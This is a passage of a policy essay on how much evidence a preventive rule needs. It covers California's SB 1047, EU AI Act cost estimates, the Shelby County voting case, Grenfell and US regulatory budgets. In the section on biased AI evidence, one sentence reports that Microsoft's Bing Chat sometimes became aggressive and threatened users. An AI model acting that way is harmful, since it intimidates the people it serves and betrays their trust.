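Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, made a more careful case in a letter to Wiener of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety", but thought that the bill concentrated on hypothetical ones and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. The tests and standards that companies would have needed did not exist yet. Lofgren also saw a risk trade-off, because developers who were liable for others' misuse of their models would stop releasing them openly, and smaller firms would lose access to them.

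Later that month, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law "at this time". They thought that controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more good. They did support the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements, which could have produced some of the missing evidence. After the veto, Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

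Since then, the fact that a harm can be demonstrated has not been enough to protect the rule against it. Lofgren's list included both discrimination and sexual deepfakes, but only the deepfakes, which the public could see, led to a new EU ban. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination, and the EU postponed its requirements for hiring software.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of its design, which selected models by their cost and computing power. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He also wanted any law to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford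 to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Newsom had announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help with the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In this case, the demand for evidence still led to a rule, though a lighter one. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

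### Uncalibrated estimates, and the argument for waiting

While SB 1047 was before the legislature, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI, which people often quote in favour of such laws, are little more than guesses. Insurers can predict car crashes from past crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike, which nobody has ever observed, from thousands of small impacts and some physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of good forecasts, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

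A good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and their scores on those are usually close. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, the average gap is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001, while luck changes individual scores far more. If the two forecast different events, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 would be enough, but nobody has a record that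 long either.

This is the tiger-repellent objection in mathematical form, since someone who exaggerates rare dangers will almost never be caught. But the argument also applies to people who are confident that the risk is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development, because governments should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is about liberty and does not show that the risk is low. They still favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and a cheap duty to report incidents might qualify.

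Dickinson and Frazier (2025) would rather wait, arguing that lawmakers "are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying" because good policy comes from experience. Their example is AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends. Waiting may be reasonable there if users' complaints reveal the harm while lawmakers can still respond. It makes less sense for a catastrophe that people might not get a chance to learn from.

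*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that policymakers should address AI's future risks now, even though they are hard to quantify. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further and claims, based on the precautionary principle, that international law already obliges states to act. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. The paper quotes an ambassador from Vanuatu, who said of climate change in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Lawyers disagree about how far the principle applies outside environmental law. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers only "cost-effective measures", so a rule's cost and effectiveness can still be questioned.

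### Removing a rule takes evidence too

If governments should act on evidence, they need evidence to repeal a rule as well as to adopt one. Lutter accepts that any reform claiming savings from removing rules needs economic analysis to support the claim. In the 1990s, Vice President Al Gore's National Partnership for Reinventing Government reported that agencies had eliminated 16,000 pages of rules and identified $28 billion a year in reduced burdens. It did not say what standards, if any, the agencies had used for the estimate, so nobody can tell how much of what they cut was useful.

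EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, comes close to the same position in its 2026 paper on EU law-making. It wants stronger impact assessments, and it wants officials to evaluate rules later and keep, change or repeal them "based on their outcomes". It also warns that simplification may in practice weaken protection. It never says outright that a repeal needs proof, but officials cannot base a repeal on a rule's outcomes unless someone has measured them.

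The EU's softening of the AI literacy duty fails this test, since legislators cited evidence only of the duty's cost. The high-risk duties had no outcomes to measure, so the test cannot settle whether to keep them. That decision depends on who has to prove their case, and timing favours those who want a delay. Before a rule takes effect, postponing it can still save companies most of the cost, and there are no results to cite in its defence. Once it is in force, companies have already spent part of the money, so repeal saves only the rest.

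## The case that a quiet record may mean the rule works

The better a preventive rule works, the harder it is to prove that it is still needed, because it removes the evidence that first justified it. The best-known statement of this problem is in Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), a voting rights case.

### The umbrella argument

The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before they changed any voting rule, even the location of a polling station. Congress's formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and had low voter registration or turnout in the 1960s and early 1970s. In 2006 Congress renewed preclearance for 25 years without changing the formula. The Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013 by five votes to four, which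 in effect suspended preclearance.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that a law that singles out some states must reflect current conditions, and that this one relied on "decades-old data". In 1965, 70% of white adults in Mississippi were registered to vote, but only 7% of Black adults were. By 2004, the Black rate was slightly higher than the white rate. Federal officials objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, and to 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

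Roberts agreed that the Act deserved much of the credit, but he did not accept this as a reason to keep preclearance unchanged. If defenders of preclearance could always attribute good behaviour to deterrence, he wrote, it would be "effectively immune from scrutiny", however clean the record became. This is the tiger-repellent objection again, although here everyone agreed that the discrimination had once been real.

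Ginsburg replied that dropping preclearance while it was still stopping discrimination was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also described a catch-22. If the Act worked, there would be less discrimination to report and opponents could call it unnecessary, but if it failed, there would be plenty to report and little reason to renew it.

Ginsburg's umbrella comparison only works if the threat of discrimination remains, and she offered evidence that it did. Local governments had to submit their planned voting changes for federal review, which left a record of what they had tried to do. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked more than 700 changes that it judged discriminatory, and local governments altered or withdrew more than 800 others. In 2001 the mayor and the all-white board of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's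 election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates had entered. The department made them hold it, and the town elected its first Black mayor.

Ginsburg could also compare the places under preclearance with the rest of the country, because another part of the Act lets people anywhere sue over discriminatory voting rules. The places under preclearance had less than a quarter of the US population but 56% of the successful lawsuits since 1982, even though preclearance was already stopping some of the worst changes there.

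Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports only 76 federal objections between 2000 and 2012, so blocked changes had become much rarer by the time the Court ruled. A lower-court judge had sorted the lawsuits by state and found that the five worst places outside preclearance had worse records than eight of the places under it. That suggests the formula covered some of the wrong places, not that discrimination had ended. Roberts himself wrote that discrimination still existed and that Congress could draft a new formula, which it had not done by 2025.

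### Voting after preclearance ended

The decision let researchers compare places that had lost a preventive rule with places that had never had it, which reviewers of safety rules can seldom do. Within a day, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal officials had blocked. North Carolina soon passed a broad set of voting restrictions, which an appeals court struck down in 2016 because they targeted Black voters with "almost surgical precision".

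It is much less clear whether fewer people voted. Researchers have mostly measured how the gap between white and minority turnout changed in places that lost preclearance, and subtracted the change elsewhere to remove national trends. Komisarchik and White find minimal changes in the Black-white turnout gap up to 2020. *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference?*, a working paper that uses survey data from 2008 to 2024 with verified voting records, also finds no evidence of harm to minority turnout or registration.

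Two other studies do find harm. Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, looked only at registered voters and found that Black turnout fell by about one percentage point relative to white turnout. Morris and Miller (2025), in *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap*, used nearly a billion voter records from 2008 to 2022. They found that the racial turnout gap grew across the country, but twice as fast in the counties that had lost preclearance. They estimated that hundreds of thousands of people did not vote because of policies that preclearance might have blocked.

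The studies cover different years and groups of voters, which may explain part of the disagreement. Restrictions may also have angered some people into voting, which would hide part of the effect, though Komisarchik and White find only limited evidence of this.

Turnout is also a poor measure of much of what preclearance prevented. Most changes the Justice Department reviewed concerned matters such as district boundaries and electoral systems, which can make a group's votes count for less without stopping anyone from voting. A town that redrew its districts to keep Black candidates off the council could still have record turnout. Komisarchik and White found no significant fall in the election of Black members of Congress, but we can infer little from that about town councils and school boards.

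Ginsburg was right that some governments would quickly adopt restrictions that preclearance had held back. More than a decade later, researchers still disagree about the effect on voters, even though officials record who votes in every election. A government that repeals a rule to see what happens may wait a long time for an answer, especially if nobody counts the harm.

### Why prevention wins few votes

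Prevention is also hard to defend politically, because people who heed a warning and escape a disaster give little credit to the person who warned them. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post about the Titanic, calls this the prophet's paradox. Politicians therefore gain more from handling an emergency than from avoiding one. Tabarrok sees the same attitude in Britain's pandemic plans, which the official COVID-19 inquiry found had focused on dealing with the impact of a disease rather than on preventing its spread.

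Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward prevention. They took results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and compared them with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each vote. The spending was either relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, or preparedness, such as flood control. They controlled for disaster damage, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

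The president's party won about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote in a county that received $10 of relief per person instead of $1. By this estimate, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

The preparedness spending that voters ignored was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 over its lifetime. The per-cycle estimate is imprecise, and their figures are compatible with anything from less than $2 to about $13. An extra dollar would probably also prevent less damage than the average dollar, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Even so, the federal government was spending only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

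Tabarrok cites this study as evidence that politicians are rewarded for dealing with emergencies. It supports that claim, but it does not establish that voters ignore prevention because they can't see it. Large preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, won no more votes than small ones. Voters also rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Spending on debris removal after storms won no votes, even though the work is easy to see. Voters may just reward politicians who send them money. Almost no preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study could not test whether voters would reward prevention if they received the money directly.

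There is some evidence that governments can make prevention popular. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

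Safety rules have a further disadvantage because companies know what the rules cost them and can complain to a minister, while the people the rules protect rarely learn that they were spared harm. With a flood barrier, taxpayers share the cost, and few of them know what they paid.

### Why the available evidence on AI may be biased

People arguing about preclearance had a long record to draw on. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider what lawmakers should do about AI when there is little record. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the evidence now available is not a fair sample of the risks.

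One reason is that companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly catch a language model that insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. Subtler biases in the words and ideas the model associates with different people often remain after that training. Standard tests may not help much. One study of safety benchmarks found that many mostly reflected a model's general capability.

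A good record can also make people careless about a hazard that has not yet caused harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

These are good reasons to expect gaps in the evidence, but we can't infer from them what the missing evidence would show. A hazard that nobody has studied properly may turn out to be small. Some of the bias may also exaggerate the harm, since an alarming chatbot conversation gets far more press attention than millions of dull ones.

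Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these statements next to a passage from a letter about California's SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking and later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

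The comparison is unfair to Lofgren in one respect. We remember the demands for proof about tobacco and fossil fuels because the dangers were real. People have also demanded proof of dangers that turned out to be minor, but nobody quotes them as a warning. The wording of a demand for evidence does not show whether it is reasonable.

The better lesson from tobacco is about who controls the research. Cigarette companies had laboratories and a strong interest in how the public understood the results. AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else, and they produce much of the published research. That is a reason to make them share what they know, whether or not it is alarming.

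### Rules that collect their own evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation to decide which rules can wait. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while a process rule limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Uncertainty about a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to report, because the reports would reduce the uncertainty.

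The paper proposes 15 goals for policy of this kind. They would give later reviewers different sorts of evidence.

| Goals | What a later reviewer could learn |
|---|---|
| A government institute that studies AI risks | Whether companies' results hold up in independent tests |
| Registration of the most advanced models; basic information about them; reports on computing power | Which systems exist, and who runs them |
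| Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks | What hazards testers found, and how developers responded |
| Monitoring after release; incident reports; whistleblower protection; labels on AI-generated content | What went wrong in use |
| Documentation of security measures; documentation of shutdown procedures | Which precautions companies had in place |
| Access to the documents for the public and regulators; comparison of companies' documents in court | Whether companies took the paperwork seriously |

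Without a legal duty to document risks, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. If an engineer reports a design fault by email and someone later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the email to show that the company knew about the fault. Lawyers therefore commonly advise companies to be careful about what they put in writing. Such a duty would make failing to record risks an offence as well, and courts could compare a careless company's records with those of its competitors.

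By Casper and colleagues' count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025 and partly adopted another five. The United Kingdom and the US federal government had each adopted only one, the goal of having a government institute. California has since adopted some of the others through SB 53.

The distinction between the two kinds of rule is not clear enough to support the argument. Many of the EU's high-risk duties, such as those on risk management and documentation, are about process, but they are expensive enough that companies lobbied to delay them. Not every process rule produces useful evidence, either. For example, a document describing how to shut a model down doesn't show whether anyone has ever needed to. It would be better to ask what each duty will let a reviewer find out.

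People who want a high standard of evidence have moved towards a similar position. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard, and called for more research on risks and possible responses. Casper and colleagues found these proposals too vague, and noted that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. In a 2025 follow-up in *Science*, many of the same authors argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Among other things, they favoured testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices and protection for outside researchers.

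Governor Newsom convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, and their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, reached similar conclusions. It recommended transparency requirements, independent assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. The experts and the bill's supporters had disagreed about how much evidence should precede strict rules, but neither side had a good argument against gathering more evidence.

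### Trial periods

Legislators can also adopt a rule for a trial period and require the data they will need to judge it. Preclearance worked partly in this way. Congress first adopted it for five years and had to renew it several times. Each proposed change and each federal objection left a record, and both Roberts and Ginsburg relied on figures from those records. A local government could leave the scheme by showing ten years of compliance, and nearly 200 did.

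A duty on AI could have the same parts. The law would set an end date, require companies to supply data from the first day, and state in advance which findings would justify relaxing or tightening the duty. This would answer Roberts's complaint that nothing could count against a deterrent.

Good data was not enough to preserve preclearance, however. Before the 2006 renewal, Congress held 21 hearings and compiled more than 15,000 pages of evidence, but it kept the old formula. Roberts called this failure to use the evidence the "more fundamental problem". Legislators have to use the evidence they collect, even if that means dropping parts of a rule they would rather keep.

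Trial periods are also risky for rules against rare catastrophes. The rule could lapse before there was evidence that it worked, so the trial would have to measure something more frequent than the disaster, such as failed safety tests or attempts at misuse that a company had blocked.

### The cost of collecting evidence

Reports cost money too. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation is generally much cheaper than a restriction, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. That is a fair answer for those three companies, but not for a small developer that has made no such promise and has no compliance staff. A threshold based on cost or computing power would exempt most small firms, but it would also miss any dangerous small model.

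Some companies fear that reports will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but point out that it would be because someone found the reports persuasive. The fear is still a practical problem, because a company that expects its reports to count against it may write them as vaguely as the law allows.

Reporting duties are also easy to cut. A report helps only if someone later reads it and makes a better decision, so its benefit is even harder to see than a safety rule's, while the hours spent writing it are easy to count. If one review abolishes a duty to report incidents, the next reviewers will find fewer incidents on file and may conclude that the danger has passed.

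Recent AI law gives this worry only partial support. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the US duty to report safety tests, and the European Commission tried to delete the public register of self-exempted systems. But the EU did not change its documentation duties for general-purpose models, and both California and Colorado ended up with laws that rely more on disclosure than their first attempts did. Disclosure may survive because legislators settle for it when they can't agree on anything stricter. Not all disclosure produces evidence, though. Colorado's notices may help a rejected applicant, but they give a reviewer no data unless someone also collects the results.

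## How reviews count costs and prevented harm

To judge a preventive duty fairly, a reviewer needs to know what it costs and how much harm it prevents. For the EU's AI omnibus, the European Commission quantified only the costs. Its figures involve a lot of guesswork and appear in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which it issued with the proposal instead of an impact assessment.

### What the AI omnibus would save

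The smallest saving is the easiest to follow. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. It started from the 222,750 EU companies that have at least ten employees and use AI. It then assumed that a third of them also develop AI, that 10% of those developers work in high-risk areas, and that 20% of this last group could claim the exemption:

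222,750 ÷ 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,485 companies

Each company would spend 2.5 hours on the registration, at €40 an hour:

1,485 × 2.5 × €40 = €148,500 a year

The share of companies using AI and the hourly labour cost come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The Commission rounded the labour cost up from €37.19. The figures of one third, 10%, 20% and 2.5 hours are all assumptions. The Commission gives a range of 5% to 15% for the high-risk share, and that range alone could halve the saving or raise it by half. The Commission also counts the full 2.5 hours every year, although a company has to register only once. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the duty would cost companies across the EU only about €1.5 million a year.

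The AI literacy duty is the largest item, and its size depends almost entirely on an assumed €1,000 per company. The Commission multiplied that by the same 222,750 companies to get €222.75 million. It had received 44 responses to a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. The published percentages imply that 36 answered the question on literacy costs. Thirteen expected to pay up to €10,000 a year and ten expected to pay more. The Commission chose a much lower figure because large companies were over-represented in the survey and because many companies train their staff anyway. Those are sensible reasons to go lower, but they don't explain why it chose €1,000 and not €300 or €3,000, which would put the saving at €67 million or €668 million.

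The saving from delaying the high-risk duties also depends on the survey. The Commission's original impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that these duties would cost companies €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, if harmonised standards existed. The Commission now estimated that these costs would rise by 34% without the standards. In the survey, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission doesn't show how it reached 34%, but that is the average if the first group expects exactly 80%, the next two expect the midpoints of their ranges, and everyone who gave no figure expects no increase. Excluding those who gave no figure raises the average to 57% and the saving from €68–204 million to €113–340 million, so not all of the Commission's shortcuts exaggerated the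 savings.

One line seems to contain a plain mistake. The Commission wanted to simplify paperwork for small mid-caps, companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. It started with 38,000 of them and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the Act affects 10% of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the Commission reports 1,250, which is roughly the result of leaving out the 41%.

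| Change | Calculation | Saving per year | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Cost per company |
| Delay the high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Cost increase expected in a small survey |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Officials each country would need |
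| Simplify paperwork for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Number of companies |
| End registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Share of systems that are exempt |

The total is €297–433 million a year. Companies will save less than that, because the final law kept a weaker literacy duty and a shorter register entry. The Commission admitted it had little evidence on compliance costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply.

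### Safety and rights without numbers

The Commission discusses safety and rights in a short chapter that contains no estimates. It expects no change in safety and doesn't consider injuries that might happen during the delay. It accepts that the delay could postpone some of the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It calls this proportionate because companies would otherwise have had to follow unworkable or extremely costly rules, which would have restricted their freedom to do business.

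The Commission may be right about that, but nobody can check, because it doesn't say how many people might lose protection or for how long. It could have made an estimate as it did for the registration duty. For hiring software, it could have multiplied the number of applicants screened by the share whom biased software rejects unfairly and by the share of those rejections that the duties would have prevented. All of these inputs would be guesses, as most of the inputs for registration were.

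*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticises the Commission for claiming to have done a cost-benefit analysis when it had only added up savings. The Commission's own handbook says officials should also assess indirect costs and lost benefits, so that "cost savings do not reduce regulatory benefits". The Centre's best example is the register, where removing entries saves €100 per company but could make the Act harder to enforce. The Commission prices a national official at €60,000 a year, so the combined saving would be gone if the missing entries created work for two and a half more officials in total across 27 countries.

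For the transfer of supervision, the Commission subtracted the 55 officials the EU would need from the 117 the member states would no longer need. The Centre therefore slightly overstates its criticism when it writes that the Commission considered no costs for any of the changes.

The Commission defended the changes as targeted and technical. Because they would leave the Act's aims alone, it expected few side effects and only limited costs of adapting to the new rules. This is convincing for the small mid-caps' paperwork, but much less so for the register. The Commission argued that registering exempt systems was a needless burden because they "do not pose significant risk". But providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, and outsiders could use the register to spot providers who had decided wrongly.

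### Break-even analysis

When nobody can estimate how much harm a duty prevents, a reviewer can instead work out how much it would have to prevent to pay for itself. This is called break-even analysis. The reviewer divides the cost of the duty by the value of preventing one case of the harm. For deaths, many governments have an official value, based largely on how much people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. The US Department of Transportation has recently used a value of more than $13 million, or roughly €12 million. For the registration duty, that gives:

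€148,500 ÷ €12,000,000 ≈ 0.012 deaths a year

The duty would pay for itself if it prevented one death every 80 years. European governments generally place a lower value on preventing a death, but even at €3 million, preventing one every 20 years would be enough.

Cost is therefore a weak argument against the register. But the calculation does not show that the register would prevent any deaths. For an entry to prevent harm, a provider must have wrongly exempted a dangerous system, someone must notice this from the entry, and a regulator must act in time. Without evidence on how often that happens, the reviewer knows only how few deaths the register would have to prevent to justify its cost.

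Deaths are also the wrong unit for much of what the high-risk duties cover, such as hiring and credit. Suppose an unfair rejection costs a job applicant €1,000 in lost pay. To justify its cost, the register would have to prevent about 149 unfair rejections a year, or one for every ten companies that register. That seems achievable, but the €1,000 is invented, and no government has an official value for being turned down by biased software.

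The method is less useful for expensive duties. The high-risk duties would have to prevent 6 to 17 deaths a year, or 68,000 to 204,000 unfair rejections, to outweigh the saving the Commission claims for the delay. Either might be realistic in a union of about 450 million people, but nobody has the data to check.

Break-even analysis can also make cheap rules too easy to defend. If a duty costs as much as the register, it breaks even by preventing just one death every 80 years. A thousand such duties would together have to prevent about 12 deaths a year, but a reviewer who approved each one because its own threshold was so low would never notice the total.

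### Regulatory budgets

Officials who work under a regulatory budget may have to cut a rule even if they know it prevents harm. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires US agencies to remove ten rules for each new one. If a health agency wanted hospitals to test their diagnostic AI every year, at a cost of $20 million, it would first have to find ten existing measures to withdraw. It would then add the $20 million to the costs of its other new rules and subtract the savings from the measures it withdrew. The net cost would have to stay within an allowance set by the White House. For the 2025 fiscal year, the net cost of new rules had to be "significantly less than zero".

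This sum excludes the patients whom the tests would save. Agencies still compare costs and benefits when they write a major rule, but they must stay within the budget even if the benefits exceed the costs. The sum also excludes the harm that the withdrawn rules prevented. An agency that repeals a rule costing $25 million a year records the same saving whether the rule prevented a hundred deaths or none.

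OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the White House office's final account for the fiscal year, reports that agencies saved $211.8 billion in present and future costs. They took 646 deregulatory actions and issued five significant new rules, a ratio of 129 to 1. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) points out that agencies counted almost anything as a removal but only significant rules as additions. Of the 646 removals, 428 were guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers.

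Many of the others no longer had any effect. The Treasury claimed $128.6 billion in savings without changing any regulations, mostly by declaring old tax guidance obsolete, some of it about laws that Congress had repealed years before. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion. Its list included security rules meant to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals, but those had not applied since July 2023, when Congress let the underlying law expire. It is hard to see what companies saved when the department formally cancelled them in 2025. If the rules had been preventing attacks before they expired, the account would not show the loss of that protection either.

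The American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) separately estimates net savings of $129.7 billion for the calendar year, mostly from two actions. Agencies have not published their calculations for each action, so outsiders cannot check the official total.

In its first year, the order probably removed fewer working safety rules than the headline suggests. The change in new rules is clearer. Agencies issued 43 economically significant rules in 2025, compared with 129 in 2024. Outgoing administrations always rush to finish rules, so a fairer comparison is with the first years of earlier presidents, when agencies issued 70 under President Biden and 54 under President Obama. An administration that dislikes regulation would have issued fewer rules even without a budget, so the order may not explain the whole drop.

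The EU has a milder version, called "one in, one out". Since 2022, the Commission has aimed to offset new burdens by removing equivalent ones in the same policy area. It also wants to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by 2029, and savings from the AI omnibus count towards that target. Officials therefore get credit for removing a register entry but not for keeping the evidence it would have provided.

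### Fire safety officials before Grenfell

In 2011, the United Kingdom introduced a regulatory budget called "one in, one out", under which a department that wanted to impose a new cost on business had to remove an equal one. The requirement later rose to two out, and by 2016 to three out. The government said that the main point was to make departments "hesitate to regulate" (Na'eem, 2026, *Passive Subjects or Custodians of the Free Market?*).

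On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people. A coroner investigating an earlier London fire, which killed six people at Lakanal House, had recommended in 2013 that the government make its fire safety guidance clearer, including the part on external walls. The government told the coroner to expect a new edition by 2017, but when Grenfell burned, it had still not published the discussion paper meant to start the review.

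Officials told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that the deregulation policy had shaped their work on the fire guidance. In 2015 they merged this work into a four-year programme to simplify all building rules, hoping that cuts elsewhere would offset any new costs. Richard Harral, who led the technical team, said they had felt they had no other option. He had assumed that even a clearer version of the guidance would count as a new burden, because builders would have to spend time reading it. Nobody asked for an exemption from the policy, and fire safety rules got one only after the Grenfell fire.

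Most of the former ministers remembered it differently. Eric Pickles, who ran the department until 2015, called the idea that the policy covered these rules "ludicrous". The Inquiry did not accept this, because documents from the time supported the officials. Pickles had personally asked the committees that enforced the policy to approve changes to building rules. In 2013 he had also criticised the Welsh government for adding to the burden on builders by requiring sprinklers in new homes.

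A fall in fire deaths made the problem worse. Gavin Barwell, who became the responsible minister in 2016, gathered from briefings that fewer people were dying in fires and that fire safety policy was working. But the overall fall in deaths was little guide to what would happen if a tower covered in combustible panels caught fire.

The Inquiry concluded that the policy had kept officials from giving ministers candid advice about risks to life, and that this was not in the public interest. Ministers accepted all of the Inquiry's findings in their formal response, the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025).

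But the Inquiry did not establish that the policy caused the fire, or that officials would have changed the guidance in time without it. It found it impossible to know whether the fire safety rules would have been exempted if someone had asked. The delay also had other causes. A review of housing standards took up much of the staff's time, and some officials treated the coroner with disdain. Research that the department ordered in 2012 did not cover fire spreading over external walls. Some of the companies involved had concealed how easily their products burned.

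Na'eem thinks the Inquiry left it unclear how the policy and the officials' own failings affected each other, and argues that the officials were not simply victims of the policy. They had heard that builders were using the dangerous panels on high-rise buildings, and they could have warned the industry. One of them, Brian Martin, testified that after the 2015 election even the answer to a frequently asked question needed political approval. That would have slowed a warning, but officials could still have asked for approval and told ministers why the warning was urgent.

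What officials believe about a budget can therefore matter more than the budget itself. No minister had to reject a fire safety rule, because officials did not press for one. The same could happen in an AI regulator under pressure to cut costs, and the public record would then contain no rejected proposal to criticise.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows how much harm a rule prevents, the outcome depends on which side has to make the case. In the United States, the main ruling on this is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either air bags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under President Reagan, it postponed the requirement and then cancelled it before it took effect. NHTSA, the road safety agency, said it could no longer be sure that the rule would save many lives, because most carmakers planned to use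 automatic belts that drivers could easily detach.

The Supreme Court found the repeal unlawful, holding that an agency must give reasons based on evidence when it cancels a rule, just as it must when it adopts one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags alone. Five also held that it had dismissed automatic belts without good evidence that drivers would detach them. Doubt about the benefits did not by itself justify the repeal. NHTSA had to reconsider, and in 1984 it issued the rule that brought air bags into many more cars.

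The ruling gives some protection to a rule with no record, but only within limits. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency must show good reasons for its new policy but doesn't have to show that it is better than the old one. The earlier ruling also applies only to agencies, so Congress could let the chemical security law expire without explanation. It doesn't bind a president who revokes an earlier president's order either, as Trump did with the order that required AI developers to report their safety tests.

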